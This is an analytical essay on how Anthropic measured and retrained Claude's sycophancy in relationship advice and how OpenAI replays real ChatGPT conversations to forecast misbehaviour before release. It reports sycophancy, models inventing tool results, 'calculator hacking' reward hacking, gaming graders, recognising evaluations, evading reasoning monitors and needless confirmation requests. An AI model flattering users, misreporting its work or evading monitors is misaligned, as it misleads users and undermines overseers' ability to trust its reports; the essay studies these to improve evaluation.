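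Keeping only unique users makes these figures closer to a count of people than of conversations, so someone who asks about the same boyfriend every evening counts once. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got sycophantic advice were more willing to return for advice. If Claude's users behave the same way, the people it flatters most will account for a disproportionate share of conversations, and the rate of sycophancy across all conversations could be higher than these figures suggest.

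Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendly behaviour when they asked.

### Choosing a target by rate and volume

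Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, so a developer who looked only at rates would have started with spirituality. Anthropic chose relationships because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations in absolute terms:

37,657 × 0.12 × 0.25 ≈ 1,130.

About 3,390 of the 37,657 conversations across all domains (9%) were sycophantic. Relationships accounted for a third of these but only an eighth of the traffic. The rate in the other domains combined was about 7%. Spirituality had a rate of 38%, but it would have needed nearly 3,000 conversations, or 8% of all requests for guidance, to produce as many sycophantic conversations as relationships, and it must have had fewer than that.

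Focusing on relationship advice seems sensible. Halving the sycophancy rate there would remove about 565 sycophantic conversations from a sample of this size and lower the overall rate from 9% to 7.5%. The spirituality figure may also be less reliable. If a user asks which saint to pray to, most people would consider it polite to answer without debating whether saints listen, but a grader looking for pushback could mark that answer as sycophantic.

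Multiplying rate by volume, though, treats every sycophantic answer as equally harmful. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions in the legal, parenting, health and financial domains, including some about medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. Health and wellness was the largest domain, with 27% of guidance conversations, or about 10,170. If Claude was sycophantic in 5% of them, an invented figure, that would be about 510 cases. Health would then deserve priority if a sycophantic answer there did more than 2.2 times as much harm, on average, as one about relationships. An answer could easily do that much harm if it told someone what they wanted to hear about stopping a drug.

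Nobody has a good estimate of harm per answer, which is a reason to use counts. Anthropic plans to build tests for the high-stakes domains, partly because some users told Claude they had turned to AI when they couldn't afford or reach a professional.

### How much pushback explains

Anthropic then looked into why relationship advice went wrong more often. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has heard only one side of the story.

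The published figures suggest that the frequency of pushback explains very little of the gap. If pushback had the same effect in every domain and nothing else mattered, the expected sycophancy rates would be

relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

other domains: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%.

That is a difference of half a percentage point, while the actual gap is about 18 points (25% against 7%). Both expected rates are also above the overall 9%, so the published figures aren't entirely consistent.

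Most of the gap must have another cause. Pushback may affect Claude much more strongly in arguments about partners and relatives than in questions about pensions. Anthropic could check this by comparing relationship conversations with and without pushback. Hearing only one side of the story may also affect Claude more than pushback does. Nearly every relationship question concerns someone who isn't there to give their version, and that is true from the first message.

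The comparison between 18% and 9% is itself biased in both directions. The grader counts giving way under challenge as sycophancy, so a conversation in which the user challenges Claude can be graded sycophantic for one more reason. But a user whom Claude flatters from the start has nothing to push back against.

This matters for the remedy. If pushback doubles the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations, as it does overall, then conversations with pushback account for about 35% of the sycophantic ones:

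(0.21 × 2) / (0.21 × 2 + 0.79) ≈ 0.35.

In the other 65%, or about 740 of the 1,130, Claude was sycophantic without any pushback from the user. Training Claude only to maintain its position when users push back would miss most of the problem, unless the training also reduced sycophancy when they don't.

### Training on invented arguments

Anthropic identified the ways people push back in conversations where Claude tends to give in, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to write synthetic scenarios about relationships. The scenarios with one-sided detail may also help with some conversations where the person doesn't openly disagree.

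For each scenario, Claude wrote two responses, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution. *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as Anthropic's final authority on how Claude should behave. The study doesn't explain how the grades changed the model, but they presumably served as a reward signal.

In an invented scenario, a user complains that her husband forgot their anniversary. Claude replies that it can't tell much from one incident. She lists nine more grievances and accuses Claude of taking his side. One possible next response agrees that he clearly doesn't respect her. The other acknowledges that she is hurt, says that ten incidents are more worrying than one, and asks what he says when she raises them. The grader should prefer the second response because it takes the new information seriously without pretending to know the husband's side.

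Difficult scenarios are useful here because training needs a contrast between the two responses. If each response has a chance q of being sycophantic, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one of them is sycophantic is

2q(1 − q).

With ordinary questions and a q of 7%, only 13% of pairs would contain such a contrast. The share rises to 37.5% when q is 25%, and to 50% when q is 50%, which a well-designed argument might achieve. A real grader can also prefer one of two acceptable responses, so the other pairs still help, but they contribute less to reducing sycophancy.

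The grades also came from a written standard, which avoids the problem with GPT-4o's thumbs-up clicks, though the model can still learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, had speculated in roughly 0.1% of its training episodes about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. That figure is for training in general, not for relationship scenarios in particular.

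The dates leave some doubt about which conversations the training data was based on. According to the study, the research shaped two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only selected companies could use. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Conversations from late April can't have influenced either model. Anthropic probably found the patterns in the earliest part of the sample or in an older one, then published figures from a larger set. This would be harmless if the patterns were stable, but some of the April conversations could have been with Opus 4.7, so the published rates may not reflect only the models that preceded the retraining.

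### The stress test

To test the new models, Anthropic took real conversations about personal guidance in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation, with Claude's earlier replies presented as their own (a technique called prefilling), and graded the next response.

Suppose an older Claude model told a user that his sister is manipulative, and he now asks a newer model, in the same conversation, to help him write a message cutting her off. The newer model treats the earlier judgement as its own. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so the easiest response is to write the message, but responding well requires it to retract a judgement it appears to have made.

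Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were both significantly less sycophantic across all personal guidance. In one of the study's examples, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after pushback. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another example, a user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge. These examples illustrate the behaviour well, but they compare the new models with Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.6.

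The stress-test rates are not comparable with the 25% from traffic. The traffic figure covers whole ordinary conversations, while the stress-test rates cover single responses in conversations that had already gone wrong. Counting whole conversations instead of single responses can by itself raise the rate substantially. If a conversation has six responses and each has an independent 4.7% chance of being sycophantic, about 25% of such conversations will contain at least one sycophantic response. A model could therefore score below 25% on the stress test and still do worse than Claude did in ordinary traffic. Halving the stress-test rate also doesn't imply that the traffic rate fell from 25% to 12.5%.

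Like OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the test may favour the new models, because some of the failures in it may have been Opus 4.6's own. In those cases, Opus 4.6 would also have been continuing its own words, and may have been more likely than Opus 4.7 to go along with them. Using only failures from models older than both would avoid this.

All the test conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic and permits the company to read it. Most users never click either button. The mix of clicks also matters, because flattery can earn approval. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining users' own judgement. The affected users at first rated those conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.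 A test set made mostly of complaints would therefore miss many of the conversations in which flattery worked. The retraining study doesn't give the number of test conversations from each button.

### An earlier version of the test

Anthropic had used the same technique before, and the results depended heavily on which conversations it chose. In a post on user wellbeing, written when the Claude 4.5 models were its newest, Anthropic reported one stress test on conversations about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles, and another on sycophancy.

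| Model | Appropriate responses, mental health | Appropriate course-corrections, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 36% | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | not reported | 37% |

In the stress test, Opus 4.5 was the best of the models tested on mental health and the worst on sycophancy. But it did very well on a different sycophancy test, in which one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the result. On that test, the 4.5 models all scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, where lower is better. The simulated conversations alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, even though the stress test suggested little progress.

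The 10% is hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations, not just ones in which Claude had answered badly, and many may have needed no correction. If Haiku was right to change course in 37% of the conversations, then at least 37% needed correction, and Opus 4.5 corrected at most 10 in 37, or 27%, of the conversations that did. But Anthropic says that Haiku's pushback can feel excessive, so the grader may have given it credit for unnecessary corrections.

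The 2026 version fixed this by using only conversations with sycophantic answers. That makes it a better test, but it also means the two sets of results can't show whether Claude improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic explained the earlier scores as a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had emphasized pushback when training Haiku 4.5 and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. So a developer can lower a sycophancy score simply by making the model more argumentative. The 2026 study doesn't report how often the new models disagreed with users who were right.

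This omission is serious for relationship advice. A woman who writes that her husband hits her is also giving a one-sided account, and a model that responds by asking how he sees it could put her in danger. A better test would also include conversations where the user's view is well founded and Claude should support it. The number of these the new model gets wrong would show the downside of the lower sycophancy rate.

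### The missing comparison model

Anthropic says in the study that, without a counterfactual, it can't claim the new training data caused the improvement, because many things change between one model and the next. The study's opening summary is worded less carefully, describing the improvement in other domains as having "generalized" from the relationship data, which assumes that the data caused it.

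An improvement across all domains could count against that explanation. If Opus 4.7 were better at following its constitution, sycophancy would fall everywhere, with or without the relationship scenarios. It would also fall everywhere if the scenarios had taught Claude to maintain its position under pushback in general. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic would need a third model, identical to Opus 4.7 except that it was trained without the relationship data. The sycophancy rates below are invented.

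| Model | Relationships | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 8% |
| New model without the relationship data | 7% | 5% |
| New model with the relationship data | 5% | 4% |

In this example, the sycophancy rate on relationships falls by half, or five percentage points. General changes account for three of those points and the new data for two. The data also lowers the rate elsewhere by one point, so its effect generalizes somewhat. Anthropic published a comparison of the first and last rows. Without the middle row, the data could account for all of the improvement or none of it.

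Training a second flagship model from scratch would be extremely expensive, but Anthropic could save a copy of the model just before adding the relationship scenarios, then finish training it with and without them. The run without them should include an equal number of scenarios on another subject, so that the effect of the relationship data isn't confused with the effect of extra practice in following the constitution. Repeating both runs a few times, perhaps on a smaller model, would show how much the result varies by chance.

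The test set would also have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. Detecting the whole fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430. Detecting the part due to the data, from 7% to 5%, takes about 2,200. The number would be lower if both models continued the same conversations, since some of the variation would then cancel out.

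A comparison model would not solve the problem with the grader. The traffic study relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a Claude model also graded the training responses. As with Clio, models from one family may miss the same problems, and here the training could make this worse. Suppose Claude's true sycophancy rate falls only from 10% to 8%, but the remaining sycophancy is subtler, so the grader detects half of it instead of 90%. The measured rate then falls by more than half, from 9% to 4%, although the true rate has fallen by only a fifth.

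Sonnet 4.5 also changed course in only 16.5% of conversations on the earlier stress test, which is a poor record for a model used to grade sycophancy. This doesn't disqualify it, because spotting flattery with written instructions is probably easier than resisting it in conversation. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that people had shared through the feedback buttons, and revised the grader's instructions, but it doesn't report how often the hand checks agreed with the grader. A much stronger check would be to have counsellors grade a few hundred responses from both models without knowing which model wrote which.

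### What later system cards measured

The simplest follow-up would be for Anthropic to repeat the original count on a fresh sample of conversations with Opus 4.7, using the same definitions and grader, and see whether the 25% has fallen. An A/B test would be better, because people who choose a new model may ask different questions from those who stay with an old one.

The system cards for Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July list neither a new count of this kind nor a repeat of the personal-guidance stress test. Their mental health tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic measured how well Opus 4.8 followed its constitution on 15 dimensions, and the model equalled or beat the company's best previous result on all of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 also scored particularly high. A model that follows the constitution closely should flatter people less, but a general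 score could stay high even if relationship advice got worse.

The cards also include a broad audit in which other models probe Claude in simulated situations over about 2,600 sessions. In one measure, which resembles the stress test, the investigating model inserts harmful messages into the conversation as though Claude had written them, and a judge scores whether Claude then behaves badly. This measure covers harmful behaviour in general, so it can't replace a test on real requests for advice.

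Early users of Opus 4.8 complained that it was mildly sycophantic and argued too much over factual claims. They had found earlier versions of the model cold and too inclined to hedge. Anthropic notes that such informal reports don't always match its measurements, and none of them concerned relationship advice. Still, they suggest that a month after publishing the study, the company hadn't found a stable balance between agreeing too much and disagreeing too much.

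Even repeating the count would show only what Claude said. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked. In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, family or professionals, so some had another opinion to weigh against Claude's. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. Interviewing users of both the old and new models could show whether less flattering advice led them to act differently, for example by talking to a partner before deciding to leave.

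## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release, 2026

OpenAI uses a method called Deployment Simulation to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Before a release, it replays recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model and counts the bad answers. After the release, it counts again in real conversations and checks how accurate the forecast was. Anthropic's study of personal guidance had also counted sycophantic conversations in production traffic, but the system cards that followed it didn't repeat the count.

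The method developed from OpenAI's research on what it called production evaluations, published in December 2025. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in that work OpenAI could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common. Forecasting the actual rate is harder, and OpenAI tested how well it could do this on several GPT-5 releases.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

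Suppose a user plans a trip to Lisbon with GPT-5.2, then asks for the total of three hotel bills. OpenAI selects that message at random and removes everything after it, including GPT-5.2's answer. GPT-5.4, the candidate for release, then answers the message in an environment that imitates ChatGPT and its tools.

OpenAI repeats this for a large random sample of messages. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list, and OpenAI adds the ones it wants to track. A grader then checks the answers for each behaviour on the list. The forecast rate for a behaviour is

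forecast rate = answers flagged / answers replayed.

OpenAI sets the grader's instructions before the release and uses the same instructions on production traffic afterwards, so a change of grader can't explain a difference between the forecast and the outcome.

If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 replayed answers, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. If the real rate turns out to be 10 per 100,000, the forecast was 1.5 times too high. OpenAI calls this the multiplicative error:

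error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A forecast of 6.67 per 100,000 would also have an error of 1.5, because it would be too low by the same factor. Ratios suit rare behaviours better than differences do. A difference of 5 per 100,000 is small for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 but large for one that occurs twice.

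### What OpenAI tested, and on whom

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, unsafe answers about self-harm and encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

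The list does not include over-refusal or flattery, the problem OpenAI's checks missed in April 2025. The listed behaviour closest to over-refusal is asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. A developer could add over-refusal and flattery, since OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as suitable for any property of a deployed model.

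OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to improve its models with their data. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by its own employees or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and its coding tool Codex, so the forecasts don't cover these uses.

The GPT-5.4 test is the most convincing because OpenAI registered its forecasts before seeing the results. It registered one set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the replay more realistic, and it registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the researchers couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. However, the main forecasts were made after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

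### Predicting whether a behaviour becomes more common

OpenAI compared the replay with its existing tests of hard prompts, which it builds from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7 (54%).

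Part of this gap comes from the extremism category, where no Thinking model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts. The hard-prompt test therefore predicted no change each time, which OpenAI counted as wrong. The table also shows the smaller changes separately, using the paper's figures.

| Cases | Replay correct | Hard-prompt tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes (13) | 12 | 7 |
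| Large changes, leaving out extremism (10) | 9 | 7 |
| Smaller changes (14) | 8 | 9 |

Counting the extremism category against the hard-prompt tests is fair, because a test on which every model scores perfectly can't detect a change. But outside that category, the replay's lead over those tests is only two cases in ten. Neither method did much better than chance on changes smaller than 1.5-fold.

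The 92% applies only to the kinds of disallowed content that the hard-prompt tests also cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omits this restriction. For large changes across all the tracked behaviours, the replay was right 84% of the time.

### Predicting the rate

The median multiplicative error across all the forecasts was 1.5. The errors for GPT-5.4 varied widely around that figure, as a selection of behaviours shows. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

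| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
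| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's most successful forecast was of how often GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results. The model did so about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. A developer with that forecast before release would have had good reason to investigate.

The result for emotional reliance is more worrying. In October 2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to avoid encouraging it and reported a fall of about 80%. The forecast suggested that GPT-5.4 would do slightly better than GPT-5.2, but the measured rate was about two and a half times as high. The rate was still low, at 32 per 100,000, but anyone relying on the forecast would have missed the increase.

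The simplest forecast, that the new model will behave exactly like the old one, also has a median error of about 1.5 on the published figures for GPT-5.4. Many behaviours barely changed between the two models, so their old rates predicted the new ones well.

OpenAI's formal tests led to a similar conclusion. For a behaviour that occurs in K of N real answers, they score a forecast p as

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

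where a lower score is better. The score depends on how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. The replay did better than the hard-prompt tests on six of nine kinds of content. To judge whether its average lead could be chance, the researchers considered every way of reversing the nine differences in score. There are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 24 of them favour the replay at least as much as the real result does, so p = 24/512 = 0.0469.

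The replay forecast 11 of 20 behaviours more accurately than the assumption that nothing changes, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). This does not support the hypothesis that the replay forecasts better.

The two p-values also changed as OpenAI revised its analysis.

| Analysis | Against hard-prompt tests | Against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | p = 0.135 | p = 0.642 |
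| Forecasts registered on 20 April | p = 0.006 | p = 0.199 |
| After corrections, with results known | p = 0.047 | p = 0.657 |

After seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake in how they calculated the hard-prompt forecasts. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Correcting both mistakes made the replay compare less favorably, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all three versions. But the researchers accept that the final comparison with hard-prompt tests is no longer confirmatory, and the forecasts made before release didn't convincingly beat those tests.

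A few common behaviours largely determine these averages. The replay's average score would have been better than the no-change forecast's if fabricated facts had been excluded, but much worse without its success on tool results. One release and 20 behaviours aren't enough to show which method is better.

OpenAI emphasizes the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these 11 cases, but choosing cases this way guarantees that the no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. Among the nine behaviours that changed less, the replay was closer in only three. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which group a behaviour will fall into.

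### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a sum but acts as though it had searched the web. In the Lisbon example, it might add up the three hotel bills in the browser and present the total as something it had looked up. The total may well be right, but the user gets a false impression of how the model found it.

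OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid a penalty.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic during the period. The researchers later replayed older conversations, using GPT-5.1 to generate new answers, and audited those answers. They concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. This is plausible, because the behaviour came from the new model and appeared in the replay even though the older model's conversations hadn't contained it. A fixed test set would have caught it only if someone had thought of the problem first.

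It is still a single success, achieved in hindsight, on a relatively common behaviour. The paper calls it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

OpenAI also predicted that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misalignment above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 answers, and its audit of production traffic found none. In a sample of 700,000 answers, a behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The argument is weakest in assuming that the audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. Ten examples among 700,000 answers would be easy to overlook, especially if they looked like ordinary mistakes.

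The GPT-5.4 forecast is a reason not to rely too much on the earlier success. Calculator hacking was by then on the list and had its own grader. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the real rate was 35.2. The replay would have helped OpenAI discover the problem in one model and then, two releases later, made the problem look almost gone.

### Why forecasts go wrong

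A replay can mislead because its environment differs from the real ChatGPT. For example, the browser tool might respond differently, or OpenAI might generate the answers with different software. A forecast can also fail because people may ask a new model for different things.

OpenAI separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages are then the same as in real traffic, so any difference in the rates, apart from chance, comes from the environment. Write A for the forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations, B for the rate in this second replay and C for the real rate. Then

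A / C = (A / B) × (B / C),

where A / B measures the effect of different conversations and B / C the effect of the environment.

Suppose A is 12 per 100,000, B is 10 and C is 30. The different conversations make the forecast 1.2 times too high, and the environment makes it three times too low. Together they make it 2.5 times too low, so the smaller error hides part of the larger one. (These rates are invented.)

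For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating answers with different software from the live service's. OpenAI has since fixed this problem.

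Users' conversations also change while a model is in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the system prompt after release may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better. The variation also makes it unreliable to compare a single week before a release with a single week after it, because the rate might have changed as much without the release.

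### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference by showing it complete conversations and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of items in traditional tests. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out its abilities.

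The researchers also read the model's reasoning as it answered.

| Share of answers in which the model | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoned about how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| reasoned that its alignment was being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

The replayed conversations are much closer to real use than the traditional tests. An average over all traffic could hide a higher rate of suspected tests among the conversations that matter most for safety, since a request for help with a poison may look like a test even when it comes from a real user. This wouldn't make the forecast less accurate as long as the model was equally suspicious of real users after release.

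However, OpenAI ran this check by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote all the earlier answers. The new model might detect that those answers don't sound like its own, and this experiment couldn't test for that.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when a model uses tools as well as writing replies. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and by the time of the replay, the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems might also cause the kind of damage that OpenAI is trying to forecast.

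OpenAI's solution is to have a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes the output that the command would probably have produced. OpenAI gives it several aids:

- the original conversation, including what the tools returned at the time
- a copy of the code as it was then, in which it can run commands safely
- a searchable database of past commands and their results
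- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

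The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so their standards for realistic output may have overlapped. OpenAI tried to make the judge more demanding over eight rounds of revisions, which helps, but a judge from another company would have been a better check. The misbehaviour rates are more reassuring. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with the same model, most rates were about the same as in real use, allowing for chance. With GPT-5.5, the replay forecast more misbehaviour in most categories.

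OpenAI sampled the tasks at random, but only from traffic for which it had a complete copy of the code. Agents that work with email, bank accounts or customer records would need different aids, and a mistake in a simulated bank account may be harder to spot than one in a program that can be run.

### Replaying public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by users in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the resulting rates with the real rates.

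The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat therefore gives a rough idea of how common a behaviour is, even though its conversations are two to three years old. It is less useful for comparing models. When OpenAI used it to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, 63.9% of the predictions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

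Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in production. An outside group with access to the model before release might therefore have found the problem. The group would have needed to see the model's tool use, but not necessarily its private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader made forecasts of misaligned behaviour only somewhat worse on average, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

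WildChat was a much poorer guide to behaviours involving tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for six such behaviours at about 37 times those for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, unless they calculated the two averages differently. It is still easy to believe that WildChat was a worse guide to these behaviours, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

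The same collection allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the answers for any misaligned behaviour. Their ranking of the models was nearly identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both.

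This is surprising, because everyday chats and elaborate tests of deception seem to measure different things. The researchers suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges could share a bias.

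### Harms that a replay can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has a roughly 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Help with a biological weapon could be that rare and still matter more than all the other failures, so OpenAI continues to test for such risks with hard prompts and people paid to attack the model.

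A possible improvement is to replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for having chosen them. Suppose questions about explosives make up 0.01% of traffic. A developer could replay 100,000 of them and find 50 dangerous answers, or 0.05%. The rate in all traffic from this source would then be

0.0001 × 0.0005 = 0.00000005,

or one in 20 million. (The figures are invented.) A random sample would have to be enormous to measure that. But the developer has to know where to look, and dangerous answers to questions on other subjects wouldn't count towards the estimate.

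The replay also covers only one answer per conversation. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates. That may be true for most of the 20 behaviours, but emotional reliance can develop over weeks. If a new model is slightly more flattering in every reply, its users may gradually write to it differently. In a replay, an older model wrote all the previous replies, so the new model had no chance to influence the user.

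People may also use a better model for new purposes. OpenAI tested the method on a series of fairly similar models, and warns that the results don't show it would work after a big change in a model's abilities. When ChatGPT gains access to users' calendars, for example, replaying earlier conversations can't show how it will handle double bookings.

The forecasts also depend on graders that read the model's reasoning, particularly for deception. A grader can identify a fabricated fact when the reasoning indicates that the claim is false, but this is harder when the reasoning is vague or incomplete. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. Replay is therefore becoming more valuable as an alternative to tests that the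 model can easily recognize, but the graders it depends on may be becoming less reliable. If a model hid its deception equally well before and after release, the forecast rate of deception would match the rate measured after release, but both would be too low.

### How system cards have used the forecasts

OpenAI included early versions of these estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, OpenAI called the method experimental and said that some of the estimates had significant biases. The estimates for GPT-5.5 suggested that it fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI thought the software that removes personal information from conversations might have caused a false alarm, and promised to investigate.

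In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz objected to this explanation, arguing that a company that hasn't had time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst until it has. This seems right for a release decision, particularly since the replay had understated GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts by a factor of two and a half. OpenAI could have done this without cancelling the release by having people check a few hundred of the flagged answers, which would probably have settled the question in days.

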